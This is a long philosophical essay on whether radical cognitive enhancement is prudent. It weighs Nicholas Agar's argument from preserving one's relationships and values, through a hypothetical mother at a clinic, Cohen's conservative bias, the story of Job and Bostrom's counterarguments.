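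Agar also argues that enhanced achievements appeal to us less because we cannot imagine ourselves achieving them. Most people will never play chess like Kasparov, but they can imagine doing so because his play is recognisably human. They can no longer put themselves in the performer's place once a performance goes far enough beyond the human range. This affects not only spectators but also someone deciding whether to enhance, who cannot picture her own future successes well enough to want them. However, being unable to picture something is poor evidence that it will be worthless, since a child cannot picture most of what she will enjoy as an adult.

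### Losing touch with one's own past

Many people who favour enhancement see it as a tool for thinking better, and they expect to keep their memories, values and beliefs. Agar replies that they overlook a change in motive. As Davies reports the argument, a person starts with a strong interest in keeping these links with her past, but after the procedure she "would have a weaker interest in maintaining those particular connections". Agar calls the result alienation from one's unenhanced past.

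Suppose the clinic preserves all the woman's memories and affections, and she goes home intending to stay close to her old friends. But friendships take effort to maintain, and after a year she may have stopped returning their calls. Although the surgery left her attachment intact, she would have let it lapse because at each moment keeping it up mattered a little less to her than something else.

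Agar explains why this is bad with a distinction much like the one between Williams's two conditions. He asks whether the later person is the same individual, but also what makes a person's continued existence meaningful or valuable to her, which he calls an evaluative approach to identity. He applies the second question both to the slow loss of interest and to a future in which the person's aims have already changed.

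The prediction is open to doubt. The Notre Dame reviewer complained that Agar relies on speculative psychology, particularly about memory over very long lives, and often on science fiction. The reviewer could just as easily imagine an enhancement that strengthened the associations between personal memories. Nobody has met a radically enhanced person, so there is little evidence for either guess. Agar's claim about motives may be a little more plausible than his claims about memory, because people commonly drift away from friends whose lives have diverged from theirs. Yet many successful people remain devoted to the town or family they came from, and some grow more devoted with age.

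### Keeping what is valuable when something better is on offer

If the enhanced life would be better, a critic can ask why the woman should keep the worse one. Davies draws an answer from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen called this attitude the conservative bias. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) contrasts it with the classical utilitarian view that a thing matters only for the value it contains. Someone who held that view would trade any good thing for a better one.

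Cohen gave two grounds for the bias. The first, which he called particular value, is that a valuable thing may matter as the particular thing it is. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and could now destroy it to make an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be finer. If he did, he would be valuing beauty but not the *David*. The second is personal value, which a thing may have because of its relation to someone. A bride keeps her wedding dress even though she could buy a more expensive and more beautiful one, because she was married in it.

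Pugh and colleagues suspect that much of the force of both examples comes from shared history. Suppose Michelangelo had enough material to make the *Eve* without harming the *David*, but as soon as he finished the *Eve* he wanted to break it up to make something even better. They think the case for stopping him would be much weaker, because nobody would have had time to grow attached to the *Eve*. If they are right, the bias protects a marriage of thirty years more strongly than one of three weeks, however happy the newly married couple are.

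Agar can use the conservative bias to answer Danaher's question about changing one's point of view. To reach the point of view from which the enhanced life looks better, the woman would have to give up something she now values, and a better replacement does not cancel that loss. This answer works equally well for one person's marriage and for the human species. It needs one adjustment, because the daughter, unlike a destroyed *David*, would still exist after her mother's enhancement. Only the mother's love and their relationship would be lost. Davies allows for this by counting a radical change in a thing's nature as a form of destruction.

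Cohen himself was uneasy about enhancement. He pictured a man replacing defective parts of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly". He also said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, because some, such as envy, are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

Pugh and colleagues still conclude that the bias supports no general objection to enhancement. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh it, although we should still regret what we gave up. He held that justice always outweighs it, and he also believed that people should not be worse off through sheer bad luck. Since nobody chooses the talents they are born with, his principles might require society to enhance the least talented.

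Some enhancements also conserve things people value. A drug that prevented ageing would preserve a person's memory, hearing and strength. Pugh and colleagues describe a man, Charles, whose pathological envy is wrecking his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. Cohen might have regretted the loss of the envy, but the drug protects the marriage, which Charles values far more.

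A thing can also change a great deal while remaining what it is. Cohen thought that All Souls, an ancient Oxford college, should not sacrifice its identity even to become better at promoting research. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has added plumbing and electricity without sacrificing its identity. A glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle would sacrifice it, however beautiful the tower was. They call a change organic when it keeps enough continuity of form and function to respect the thing's history, though they admit that this idea is hard to define precisely.

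They also distinguish improving something from replacing it. A man who leaves his wife for someone cleverer treats her as replaceable, whereas parents who educate a child improve her for her own sake and love her as she is. Enhancement looks more like education, because the same person emerges from it. But this does not fully answer Agar's worry. Improving one person can still end her relationship with another, and the distinction would be little comfort to the enhanced woman's husband.

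For Pugh and colleagues, the bias mainly constrains how people should enhance themselves. It gives people most reason to be wary of changes so radical and immediate that they break the connection with what came before, which fairly describes what the clinic offers. In the woman's case, however, the bias also supports going ahead, because her daughter is irreplaceable. If the illness is fatal and enhancement offers the only hope of a cure, the woman may have to give up some of the love for her daughter that refusing would preserve in order to save her.

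### Couples, and Job's second family

Davies thinks most people hold the conservative bias most firmly about close relationships. People don't abandon a friend merely because someone promises a better one, and someone who would has perhaps not understood friendship. Companionship is an internal good of friendship and marriage in general. A husband might get more of it, or get it more easily, from another woman, but he is committed to finding it with his wife. Davies calls companionship with her a good that is internal to a particular relationship in a personal way, and he thinks such goods support Agar's argument better than the goods of chess do.

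Agar describes two couples. In the first, a woman undergoes radical cognitive enhancement and her partner does not. The interests that held them together now seem too simple for her, and they come to relate to each other somewhat like an adult and a child. Adults have rich and loving relationships with children, but they cannot build an adult life around the activities they share with them. In the second couple, both partners enhance. They remain equal in ability, but Agar expects their new capacities to lead them to such different interests that they end up with little in common.

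He thinks each couple would have strong reason to avoid these outcomes even if both partners could be sure of finding new relationships that better suited their enhanced selves. Agar and McDonald make a related point in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017). In the Bible, Job is a rich and devout man whom God allows Satan to test. Job loses his livestock and servants to raiders and fire from heaven, and his seven sons and three daughters die when a great wind knocks down the house they are in. After the trial, God gives Job twice the livestock he had. Job also has seven more sons and three more daughters, and these daughters are the most beautiful women in the land.

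In the Book of Job, God gives Job fourteen thousand sheep to replace the seven thousand he lost, and new children to replace those who died. The new sheep more than make up for the lost ones, but modern readers rarely think the same of the children. It would be grotesque to tell Job that he had done well because his new daughters were prettier. If someone had offered him the exchange beforehand, he would have had every reason to refuse it. The comparison suggests that an enhanced person's new relationships, however good, cannot compensate for the loss of the ones she had before. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* concludes that this potential loss gives almost all people a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement.

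The parallel with Job is imperfect. His first children died, which was terrible for them as well as for him, and he presumably went on loving them. The enhanced person stops loving people who are still alive, and so feels no grief. Some people will find that a comfort. Others will think it makes the prospect worse, just as Job's story would be worse if he had forgotten his first family when the second arrived. Both groups can accept that the story shows we judge an exchange of loved ones by more than the quality of the relationships on each side.

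Agar depends on his predictions about the couples to show that enhancement would end any relationship, because the story cannot show this. Equality may matter for the couple in which only one partner enhances. Davies cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who suggests that some relationships may depend on "viewing one's friend or lover as one with equal standing". If so, the enhanced woman might still love her partner, but no longer as an equal. Agar mentions a similar difficulty between parents and children. In John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, human parents fail to relate to children whose minds far exceed their own.

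But partners can have equal standing without equal intelligence. Many couples differ greatly in education or quickness and still treat each other as equals, because each takes the other's wishes and judgement seriously and neither gets to decide alone. A radical gap in intelligence would make this harder. If one partner could foresee the outcome of every decision, she might have no reason to consult the other except politeness. More troublingly, Agar argues elsewhere in *Truly Human Enhancement* that radical cognitive enhancement would probably raise a person's moral status, so that her interests counted for more than an ordinary person's. If so, the partners would be unequal in the sense that Kolodny's condition forbids, however they behaved. Anyone who thinks all persons have the same moral status can reject Agar's premise, and should then worry less about the marriage.

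Kolodny also offers Agar's critics some support. He argues that love cannot be explained by features a person has independently of the relationship, such as wit or beauty. If he is right, the enhanced woman did not love her partner for being as clever as she was, and she still has her reason for loving him now that he is less clever than she is, because their history together is unchanged. But people sometimes fall out of love when they still have every reason to stay in it, so this argument is only about what she would have reason to feel.

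Davies thinks Agar's forecast is too gloomy. Very intelligent people often enjoy simple things, provided they have other stimulation. An enhanced woman and her unenhanced partner could still share sport, sex, food and travel. Davies also lists conversation, which seems more doubtful if she can predict what her partner will say. The couple would be in trouble if he insisted that she do only things he could enjoy too, but the marriage might well survive if he left her room to use her new abilities.

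Dementia is a real case in which two partners come to differ greatly in mental ability, and Agar himself sees some parallels between it and enhancement. Davies observes that when one partner develops dementia, the relationship changes a great deal but does not lose its value. This is encouraging, because the healthy partner, who corresponds to the enhanced woman, often remains devoted for years. But Davies cautions against relying too heavily on the comparison. A person with dementia needs care, which gives the other partner a motive to stay, and may be only dimly aware of the gap between them. An unenhanced husband could look after himself and would know how far behind he had fallen. Couples would also avoid dementia if they could, and radical enhancement might open a wider gap than dementia does. Finally, dementia leaves the healthy partner's values as they were, whereas enhancement would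 change the mind of the partner whose affection is in question. The devotion of carers is therefore rather weak evidence about whether affection would survive a change in the carer.

Davies points out that Agar gives no positive reason to expect the couple who both enhance to drift apart. Intellectual capacity influences people's passions, but so do temperament and upbringing. A music-lover who outgrew Bach might turn to music deeper and more complex than we can now imagine, and she would still be a music-lover. If she and her partner had built their life around music, they could go on sharing it.

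Agar could argue that if enhanced minds have far more possible interests, as Yudkowsky suggests, two people choosing independently would be less likely to choose the same ones. But couples influence each other's choices. One partner might take up tennis because the other plays, and a couple who wanted to stay together could explore their new abilities together.

The music example also raises the question of how narrowly to describe a desire. "They both love music" will remain true if she turns to one kind of enhanced music and he turns to another that leaves her cold. But they may have valued something more specific, such as playing Bach duets on Sunday evenings, and that could disappear even though their love of music remained. Davies mentions Michael Hauskeller's doubt that even this would happen. Hauskeller finds it hard to believe that Mozart is great only in comparison with other composers.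 If Mozart's music is good in itself, enhanced listeners should hear that more clearly, and they might keep listening to Mozart alongside whatever came next.

### How much the reason weighs

Davies partly agrees with Agar. Many people care about keeping their particular relationships, which radical cognitive enhancement may threaten. These people therefore have a pro tanto reason to refuse it, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. That reason has little force for people who do not see their relationships as central to who they are. Some people also dislike who they are and might welcome the change of attitude that Agar fears.

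Davies assumed that Agar meant the argument to apply to everyone, but in his letter Agar makes the narrower claim that radical enhancement would be irrational for "the vast majority of us". He also accepts exceptions. He thinks it is sensible to risk death by jumping from a car speeding towards a cliff, and he would favour having posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse. So Agar and Davies agree that the reason against radical enhancement can be outweighed, but they disagree about how often it will be.

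Davies suspects that the benefits of enhancement may quite often outweigh the danger to relationships. Agar objects only to radical enhancement, and an enhancement is radical only if it is very powerful. So by the time the danger becomes serious, the benefits will also be very large, perhaps large enough to justify the risk.

This is a good point, but it depends on what the benefits are. The woman at the clinic has to weigh them before she changes. A cure for her daughter is a benefit by her present standards, and so are most of the things people want from enhancement for the sake of others. The capacity to enjoy music she cannot yet imagine is harder to count. If she values it as her enhanced self would, she has adopted the standpoint that Agar tells her she need not adopt. If she counts only what she now has reason to want, the benefits of greater intelligence may level off while the danger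 to her relationships keeps growing. An increase just large enough to find the cure might give her nearly everything she wants, and a further thousandfold increase might add only risk.

Agar appeals to the precautionary principle, which is often used in environmental policy, to decide in favour of refusal. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he takes it to mean that even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome is enough to rule a policy out, unless its supporters can show that the outcome will not occur. Danaher replied by citing Neil Manson, who showed that the principle is a template. Anyone applying it must specify what kind of damage warrants precaution, how strong the evidence linking the activity to the damage must be, and what remedy to adopt. Different answers yield very different principles, and Danaher thought Agar had not yet said enough to show which one he meant.

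If the mere possibility of catastrophe rules out an option, it rules out refusing too, because the daughter may die. If the principle requires good evidence, Agar has to provide more than science fiction and plausible guesses about couples. It is also unclear how the woman should respond. She could refuse outright, ask for a smaller increase, or wait until the clinic has treated other parents and see how they behave towards their children.

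### The comparison with segregation

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a different objection. He wondered whether Agar's position was any better than that of people who feared other radical changes to their values, though he allowed that those changes might not be transformative in Agar's sense. He noted that *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* appeared at the height of American anti-Communism, when many people thought that Communists had been brainwashed into an alien creed and were converting others. He imagined that the Romans had felt similarly about the early Christians. White southerners who defended racial segregation in the 1960s also saw integration as a radical change that threatened their fundamental values.

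Blackford makes a related point about whole societies: a rule that protects existing values also protects bad ones. If our ancestors had foreseen how their descendants' values would change, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and many old reasons for going to war.

Agar wrote his letter to answer a different critic, but it suggests his best reply here. He claims only that most people would be imprudent to become posthuman, not that posthumans are inferior, and he has no objection to children being born into a posthuman society. Segregationists called other people inferior and used the law to restrict their lives. The injustice to black Americans was plain at the time, so one could condemn segregationists without knowing what their grandchildren would think. By contrast, a mother who declines an operation because she wants to go on loving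 her daughter wrongs nobody by loving her.

This reply works well against the comparison as a moral charge, but it leaves a puzzle about prudence. A segregationist who built his life around his beliefs might learn that a year in an integrated town would change his mind. On Davies's version of the argument, which rests on personal importance, he seems to have a reason to stay at home. Agar's original version gives a more comfortable answer, because segregation was the custom of a particular society and not a value people hold because they are human. The appeal to the species may therefore be more useful than Davies and Blackford suppose, provided someone can draw up a credible list of human values that includes love for one's children and excludes local prejudices.

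A defender of the personal version could instead accept that the segregationist has some reason to avoid the town, just as he has a reason to avoid anything that would upset the life he has made, but argue that this reason counts for very little against what he owes to other people. He may not even have this reason if his attachment to segregation rests on false beliefs about race. Losing it would then be like losing a desire to win the respect of a brother who already respects him. The woman's love for her daughter, however, does not seem to rest on any mistake that a cleverer person would correct.

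The comparison with segregation applies more strongly to Agar's argument that other people should not enhance. He fears that beings of higher moral status, whom he calls post-persons, might sacrifice ordinary persons for important goals, as scientists now sacrifice animals in cancer research. He would therefore restrict what others may become in order to protect the position of those who stay as they are. The resemblance is still only partial, because Agar wants ordinary people to keep equal protection, while segregationists wanted to keep a privilege. The reviewer answered that post-persons might well have better moral judgement than we do. They might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that we badly underrate the interests of animals, and treat us with more consideration than we show to other species. The woman's own reason for hesitating would remain even if every enhanced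 person were kind.

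## The case for accepting: enhancement as further growth

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from adopting some posthuman way of living. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be horrible, as some human lives are, and that some people may have good reason to stay as they are.

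These claims are compatible with much of what Agar says. According to Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Agar holds only that radical enhancement could seriously threaten a person's identity, not that it must destroy it. Bostrom's claims about what is possible could be true even if Agar is right about what is likely. The woman at the clinic would then know that some form of enhancement could be good for her, but not whether the clinic is offering that form.

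Bostrom imagines how enhancement might feel. At first you concentrate better, notice patterns in music that you had always missed, and feel a deeper warmth for the people you love. You stop watching four hours of television a day, join a jazz band and start a novel. By your 170th birthday you speak a language that can express thoughts no unenhanced person could have, and you play a game that is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years. But early on, while your abilities are still within the human range, you also give up weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who talk about things that now seem more important than football. Bostrom treats this change of friends as part of the improvement, but Agar would probably see it as the first loss.

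### What gifted people want

One way to find out what a condition is worth is to ask people who are in it. Most people who have become paraplegic find life with paraplegia worth living, though many able-bodied people think it would not be. Bostrom thinks the people who have become paraplegic are usually the better judges of this. He applies the same reasoning to mental abilities, suggesting that people who already have an ability to a high degree know best whether more of it would be worth having.

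Talented people seem to want more talent. A gifted musician is likely to put more effort into improving than someone with no ear for music. Part of the reason may be that a slight improvement at the top brings large gains in money and fame. To remove those incentives, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints but no audience. He guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard as the others to get better. Additional ability doesn't seem to lose its value the way money does, where a hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He thinks it would be strange if every gain up to the top of the human range were worth having for its own sake and every gain beyond it were worthless.

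Bostrom admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He also points out that if people become very able mainly by working at it, the most able will tend to be those who wanted the ability most from the start. Their desire for more would then reflect that original desire, not anything they had learnt about the ability's worth. Research on attitudes to enhancement could help settle this, but *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* notes that empirical studies have only recently turned to radical methods such as brain-computer interfaces.

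Even if the gifted are good judges of having a talent, they may know little about what people might lose by acquiring one suddenly. Most of them developed their abilities alongside their friendships and families, so they never had to risk one for the other. People with paraplegia have been through a sudden change, so they are better witnesses on this point. But Bostrom observes that outsiders underestimate how well these patients adapt. That is encouraging if someone adapts to a wheelchair while caring about the same people as before, but it would be much less so if she adapted by ceasing to care about them.

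*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, a recent paper on whether AI simulations of a person could help her make major decisions, gives a more everyday version of Agar's pod people, someone who knows that joining a cult would turn her into an enthusiastic member. Bostrom could reply that enhanced people, unlike cult members, would reason well. That is a real difference, and it supports trusting the enhanced self about questions of fact, such as how to treat the daughter's illness. It is harder to say whether better reasoning would also make the enhanced self the better judge of how much the daughter matters, and Bostrom presents the argument only as prima facie evidence.

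### A larger range of lives

Bostrom also argues that it would be surprising if all the best lives were open to someone with human capacities, since people have explored so little of the range of possible lives. Posthumans could live in far more ways than humans can, because they could live longer and have thoughts and emotions that humans cannot. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains great riches.

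In another essay, Bostrom asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they had stayed alive and healthy until now. He suggests that they might have gone on growing as artists and men, though he allows that they might instead have turned into rigid old grumps who talked only about the achievements of their youth.

The argument makes it likely that P contains some wonderful lives, and presumably some dreadful ones too. But P could be much larger than H without containing all of H. A chess match that gives the woman and her brother each a fair chance of winning is possible in H, but may not be in P if he stays as he is. The villagers also have an easier choice than she does. They can leave the valley with their tastes and families intact, so they will recognise good farmland when they find it, whereas her enhanced self may want something else.

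### Bloggs, Haydn and seven conditions

Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own by every standard he accepts. It doesn't follow that becoming Haydn would be good for Bloggs. Bostrom considers three reasons it might not be good for him. Bloggs might not survive the change, he might have commitments he could no longer keep, or what is good for him might depend on the way of life he already has.

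To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills, and his whole personality. Bostrom thinks someone could become posthuman without losing them. He also rejects the philosopher Walter Glannon's argument that a life longer than about two hundred years would be undesirable because memories and plans could not connect its stages over that much time. Bostrom replies that, by the same reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children have no plans that stretch decades ahead.

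Bostrom concedes that survival is less certain when the enhancement is cognitive or emotional. He thinks the case for saying that a person keeps her identity is strongest if seven conditions hold:

- (a) The changes add new capacities or improve old ones, without sacrificing any she already has.
- (b) They take place gradually, over a long period.
- (c) She chooses every step freely and competently.
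- (d) Her new capacities do not stop her from using the old ones from time to time.
- (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) She keeps many of her relationships and social connections.
- (g) The change fits the story of her life and her conception of herself.

The clinic's offer does badly by these standards. It fails condition (b) because it would raise the woman's intelligence all at once, and it gives her one decision instead of the series that condition (c) describes. Condition (a) may be hard for any clinic to meet, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that biomedical enhancements improve particular traits, not whole persons, and so involve trade-offs. Condition (d) is a problem for chess, since a player who sees the best move at a glance may be unable to work it out slowly as she used to.

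Conditions (e) and (f) assume that the desires and relationships in dispute will survive. If premise 3 and Agar's predictions about his two couples are correct, nobody could satisfy them through radical cognitive enhancement, however slowly and freely she did it. Bostrom can fairly answer that he is only describing the circumstances in which identity is safest, but he still needs a reason to think those circumstances could arise.

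Agar argues that even the memories in condition (e) would be at risk. *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains that, on his view, remembering one's life means reconstructing it with one's current mental resources. If enhancement changes those resources enough, the old life may seem so insignificant that the enhanced person no longer really remembers it as her own. The woman's doctors have promised that she will remember her daughter in every detail, which would answer this particular worry. But a person can have a complete record of someone's life and still be indifferent to it.

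Condition (e) is also loosely worded. The enhanced self could keep the woman's curiosity, faith, sense of justice and wish to win at chess, and so have "many" of her basic desires, but no longer love her daughter. She would probably still be the same person, but her future would not meet Williams's other requirement, that it be suitably related to her present aims.

Bostrom doesn't insist on all seven conditions. He thinks we should hold technological changes to the same standard as other large life changes, such as migration, a new career or a religious conversion. This seems reasonable, but that standard does not always favour going ahead, since most people would think hard about a conversion if they expected it to end their marriage.

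Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, gives a different reason for not insisting that a person keep her basic traits. He imagines a man called Smith who can take a pill to weaken an emotion such as aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violent aggression. The change might affect traits central to how Smith sees himself. Douglas thinks this may still give Smith no reason to refuse, because we plausibly have reason to preserve our fundamental traits only if they have some positive value.

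If Douglas is right, a segregationist who has built his life around segregation may have no reason to protect his attachment to it. Cohen, who was reluctant to eliminate even envy, might not have agreed. The segregationist would also say that his attachment does have value, so Douglas needs a standard that doesn't depend on what each person cares about. Douglas's point does little to help persuade the woman to accept, because a mother's love for her child has positive value on almost any view. Douglas also assumes that Smith's pill will have only the effects needed to improve Smith's motives, plus whatever follows from those effects, and the clinic cannot promise anything similar.

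Another recent paper, *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, reports two further defences of changing oneself. The philosopher David DeGrazia doubts that altering a person's core traits is morally problematic if she autonomously consents to it. Bublitz and Merkel argue that enhancement can help people be authentic if authenticity means creating oneself according to one's values rather than discovering a true self. DeGrazia's point may show that other people have no right to stop the woman, but her consent would not make the result good for her. Bublitz and Merkel's argument applies to her only if the procedure leaves her with the values she meant to live by.

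### Commitments and ways of life

Suppose Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her most important wishes, and one of those wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom agrees that becoming posthuman might then be bad for him, even if he would live longer and understand more. But Bostrom regards this as a special case, because some people have no commitments that important, and people could still keep most of the commitments they do have. With greater capacities, they could finish their projects more reliably, and Bostrom thinks they could often keep their commitments to other people too.

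His answer is mainly about ability. Enhancement would certainly make Mr Bloggs better able to look after his wife, and the woman at the clinic better able to find a cure. But Agar worries that they might no longer want to. A promise, like a contract with the clinic, can ensure that they do the work, but it can't preserve their affection.

The third reason for doubt is that what is good for human beings may be to flourish in a human way of life, just as what is good for a clover is to flourish as a clover. If so, becoming posthuman could not be good for them, any more than turning into a rhododendron could be good for a clover. Bostrom replies that a clover has interests only in a metaphorical sense, like a clock that "needs" winding, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she is interested in, or would be under certain conditions. Nor do people have a single function. A farmer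 may also be a singer and a mother, and being a farmer does not settle whether she should remain one.

He also considers whether human nature gives us a purpose that would rule out enhancement. If our purpose were to spread our genes, the best life for a modern man might consist of donating as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics, which no moral philosopher believes. If our purpose were to develop our reason, as philosophers since Aristotle have suggested, we would have reason to welcome a more powerful intellect.

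These are good replies to anyone who derives the human good from human nature. They are weaker against Agar's argument, which is based on what we care about and not on a natural function. Bostrom himself accepts that people's interests come partly from what they care about.

Like Davies, Bostrom expects simple pleasures to last, since someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs and birdsong. He answers the worry that a posthuman would have no equals by saying that there could be more than one, and he assumes a society of posthumans throughout. In such a society the woman would have company, though not necessarily her brother's.

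### Growing up as a precedent

Everyone who reaches adulthood has been through a vast increase in mental capacity, and Bostrom uses this to test identity-based objections to enhancement. If we define identity loosely enough for a baby and the adult she becomes to count as the same person, she could also remain the same person through other changes no more profound, including some that would make her posthuman. If we define it more strictly, growing up may disrupt identity, but nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. The objection therefore fails under both definitions. Bostrom adds that if people normally developed into posthumans, we would pity anyone who failed to, just as we now think it a misfortune if a child does not develop normal adult capacities.

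The test works only for changes no more profound than growing up, and it is about identity. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord offer a comparison more directly about desire. As Philosophical Disquisitions describes it, children want to climb trees, play hide-and-seek and read comics, and many of these desires fade as they mature. Most adults are still glad to have grown up, because they have gained interests they could not have had as children. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who welcome this first transition but reject a second are biased towards the way things are.

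Bostrom's example of such a gain is romantic love. A young child struggles to understand why adults make so much fuss about it, and we may be in the same position with emotions that only posthumans could feel. But romantic love adds to what a child already feels, and she does not have to stop loving her parents to experience it.

The comparison may help Bostrom more than he says. Children lose interest in hide-and-seek, but most keep loving their parents. If growing up is a guide, the woman should expect to lose pastimes and keep attachments, which is roughly what she would want. However, unlike the clinic's procedure, human maturation was shaped by evolution, and children who stopped caring about their families as they grew up would probably have fared badly.

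Agar thinks the comparison is misleading for two reasons. First, the break between unenhanced and enhanced selves would probably be much sharper than the one between child and adult. Children acquire skills through years of practice. Agar contrasts this with a device that replaces the parts of the brain responsible for mathematics and makes its owner a better mathematician with hardly any effort.

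Agar's second reason is that growing up is worthwhile because it leads to adulthood, so someone who is already an adult has no similar reason to go through another such change. He defines an adult as someone with the physical, cognitive and emotional resources to make final and decisive plans about her life. Childhood prepares her to make such plans, so her wishes as a child about the direction of her life lack authority.

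Danaher objected that this comes close to settling the question by definition, since it makes adulthood the stage after which no further change of plan is desirable. He also found it unclear whether adults have authority because of their capacities or authority is part of what Agar means by adulthood. Agar replied that adults' authority comes from their capacities. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasively she argues, because they expect her better-informed adult self to reject the choice.

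If greater capacities give a self more authority, a radically enhanced self might seem to have more authority than any ordinary adult. Agar accepts this for people who expect to undergo radical enhancement, and thinks they should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. But he thinks that people who don't expect to be enhanced can ignore what a merely possible enhanced self would judge. Children could escape the authority of their adult selves in the same way, by resolving never to grow up. Most don't, he says, because although they love their toys, they are also excited about doing what their parents do.

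This makes the enhanced self's authority depend on whether the woman decides to create that self, so it gives her no basis for the decision.

### Mature interests and the Peter Pan pill

A "Peter Pan" pill that kept a child from ever growing up would also keep her childish values from changing. This case tests Agar's view, because he thinks she would be unwise to take the pill, yet he advises adults not to give up what they value for something new. He can't explain the difference by appealing to the wishes of her adult self, because if she took the pill, that self would never exist. He needs some other reason to think that she should let her values change.

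A reviewer of an earlier draft by Davies raised much the same problem. If, under the conservative bias, people should keep a present source of value when a better one is available, it seems that children should keep their childhood. Agar answers that growing up leads to mature interests, which are more stable than a child's and allow a person to make lasting plans. He says there is "something a bit tragic about growing up", but thinks the gain justifies the loss. A second transformation would mean giving up a stage of mature interests instead of gaining one.

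Adults' interests can change too, but according to Agar, the interests they lose do not become completely meaningless to them, as a child's might. A woman who gave up rowing at forty can usually remember why she used to get up at five in the morning to do it, but she may have no idea why she insisted on wearing the same hat for a month when she was four. If radical enhancement made her marriage as unintelligible to her as the hat, that would be a greater loss than an ordinary change of interests.

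Agar adds that children have adults to guide them. Parents can stop a child from committing herself too early to something she will later regret, because they know roughly what adults care about. The first people to enhance themselves would have no posthumans to guide them. They would know that some of their projects might soon seem worthless, but not which ones, and Agar thinks this would undermine their commitment to all of them.

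Danaher found this weak, since as soon as one person has enhanced herself, she can guide the next. The first patient would still have no guide, but later ones could learn a lot by asking what had happened to earlier patients' marriages and children. They would have to be careful about accepting advice, because a guide who no longer cared about her family might sincerely report that she had lost nothing important.

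### Knowing where to stop

If it is prudent to enhance once because greater capacities make life better, it may be prudent to enhance again for the same reason. Agar argues that people who accept this could have to keep enhancing forever. They would never reach a stable period like adulthood, since at every stage they would be preparing for the next. Danaher calls this perpetual childhood. Agar's example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's goal of saturating the cosmos with our intelligence. That project would end if the cosmos is finite, but not for a very long time.

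Davies takes the danger seriously, and compares it to walking along an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further you go, with softer sand, better swimming and nicer drinks at the bars. Anyone who keeps walking for ever will never sit down and enjoy the beach. Some groups will settle where they came in, and some may get trapped into walking on. Davies thinks most of us could decide at some point that we had walked far enough. The point would be somewhat arbitrary, but people often draw such lines without much trouble.

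Agar anticipates this answer. He says that if we are going to stop somewhere, we should stop at what we now call adulthood, because we don't regard it as just another stage of development. He thinks "the human pattern" of life is more valuable than one that stops at an arbitrary level of enhancement. Davies replies that the conservative bias protects things of value, not merely the way we now see things. The value lies in having some period of stability, and an enhanced life could include one. People already settle down at very different ages, some happily and some with regret, so there may be no single human pattern to preserve.

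Davies is more convincing about the value of stability than about the ease of stopping. Someone who sets out along a beach intending to sit down after a mile will probably still want to when she gets there, because walking doesn't change her tastes. Enhancement might change them, so an enhanced person might no longer want to stop where she had planned. The woman could decide to stop as soon as she was clever enough to cure her daughter, which would be a much less arbitrary stopping point than most. But her enhanced self would have to carry out the decision, and by then might be more interested in the next enhancement. She might do better to have the clinic agree in advance to go no further.

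### Slow change and the couple in politics

Danaher asked why people should not become posthuman slowly, so that each stage kept strong links with the one before. The result would be a very different being, but an adult is also very different from the infant or the fertilised egg she developed from. Agar answered that an abrupt change may be more frightening, but a gradual one can still be worth resisting. Sudden dementia would be terrifying, but we should also try to prevent dementia that develops over many years.

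The comparison with dementia shows that gradualness cannot make a bad change good. Someone whose dementia advances slowly also has strong links between each month and the next, but she still loses what she cares about. However, everyone agrees that dementia leaves people worse off, while Agar and Danaher disagree about whether the final state of enhancement would be worse for the person who reaches it. The example therefore gives no independent reason to expect that it would be.

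Davies quotes Agar speaking rather approvingly of gradual movement towards the goals of radical enhancement, provided it would not stop us from relating to our former selves, our children and our fellow citizens. Davies suggests that slow change has the further advantage of letting people influence each other as they change. If a husband notices that his wife has lost patience with their old conversations, he can try new ones, but he would have no such opportunity if she came home transformed.

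The reviewer of Davies's paper suspected that suddenness was the whole problem. If two lovers drift apart over several years, even because one of them has undergone enhancement, we don't regret it as we would if it happened overnight. Davies replies that how sudden a change is and how radical it is are separate questions. Many small changes can add up to a radical one, and a person may have reason to resist the total change even if they have no reason to regret any single step.

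He illustrates this with a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years the work draws them apart, until they stay together only for convenience and to show voters a stable family. The change is gradual, and by the end neither minds. They look back on their early love as naïve. Yet Davies thinks that if they had foreseen this at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to prevent it.

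The example is also a problem for Bostrom's conditions. The couple changed gradually, as (b) requires, and we can suppose they chose every step freely, as (c) requires. They might even regard the change as a natural part of their life story, which would satisfy (g). Yet they lost what they had valued most at the start. A series of free choices protects people only if they can see where it is leading or stop from time to time to compare themselves with who they were at the start.

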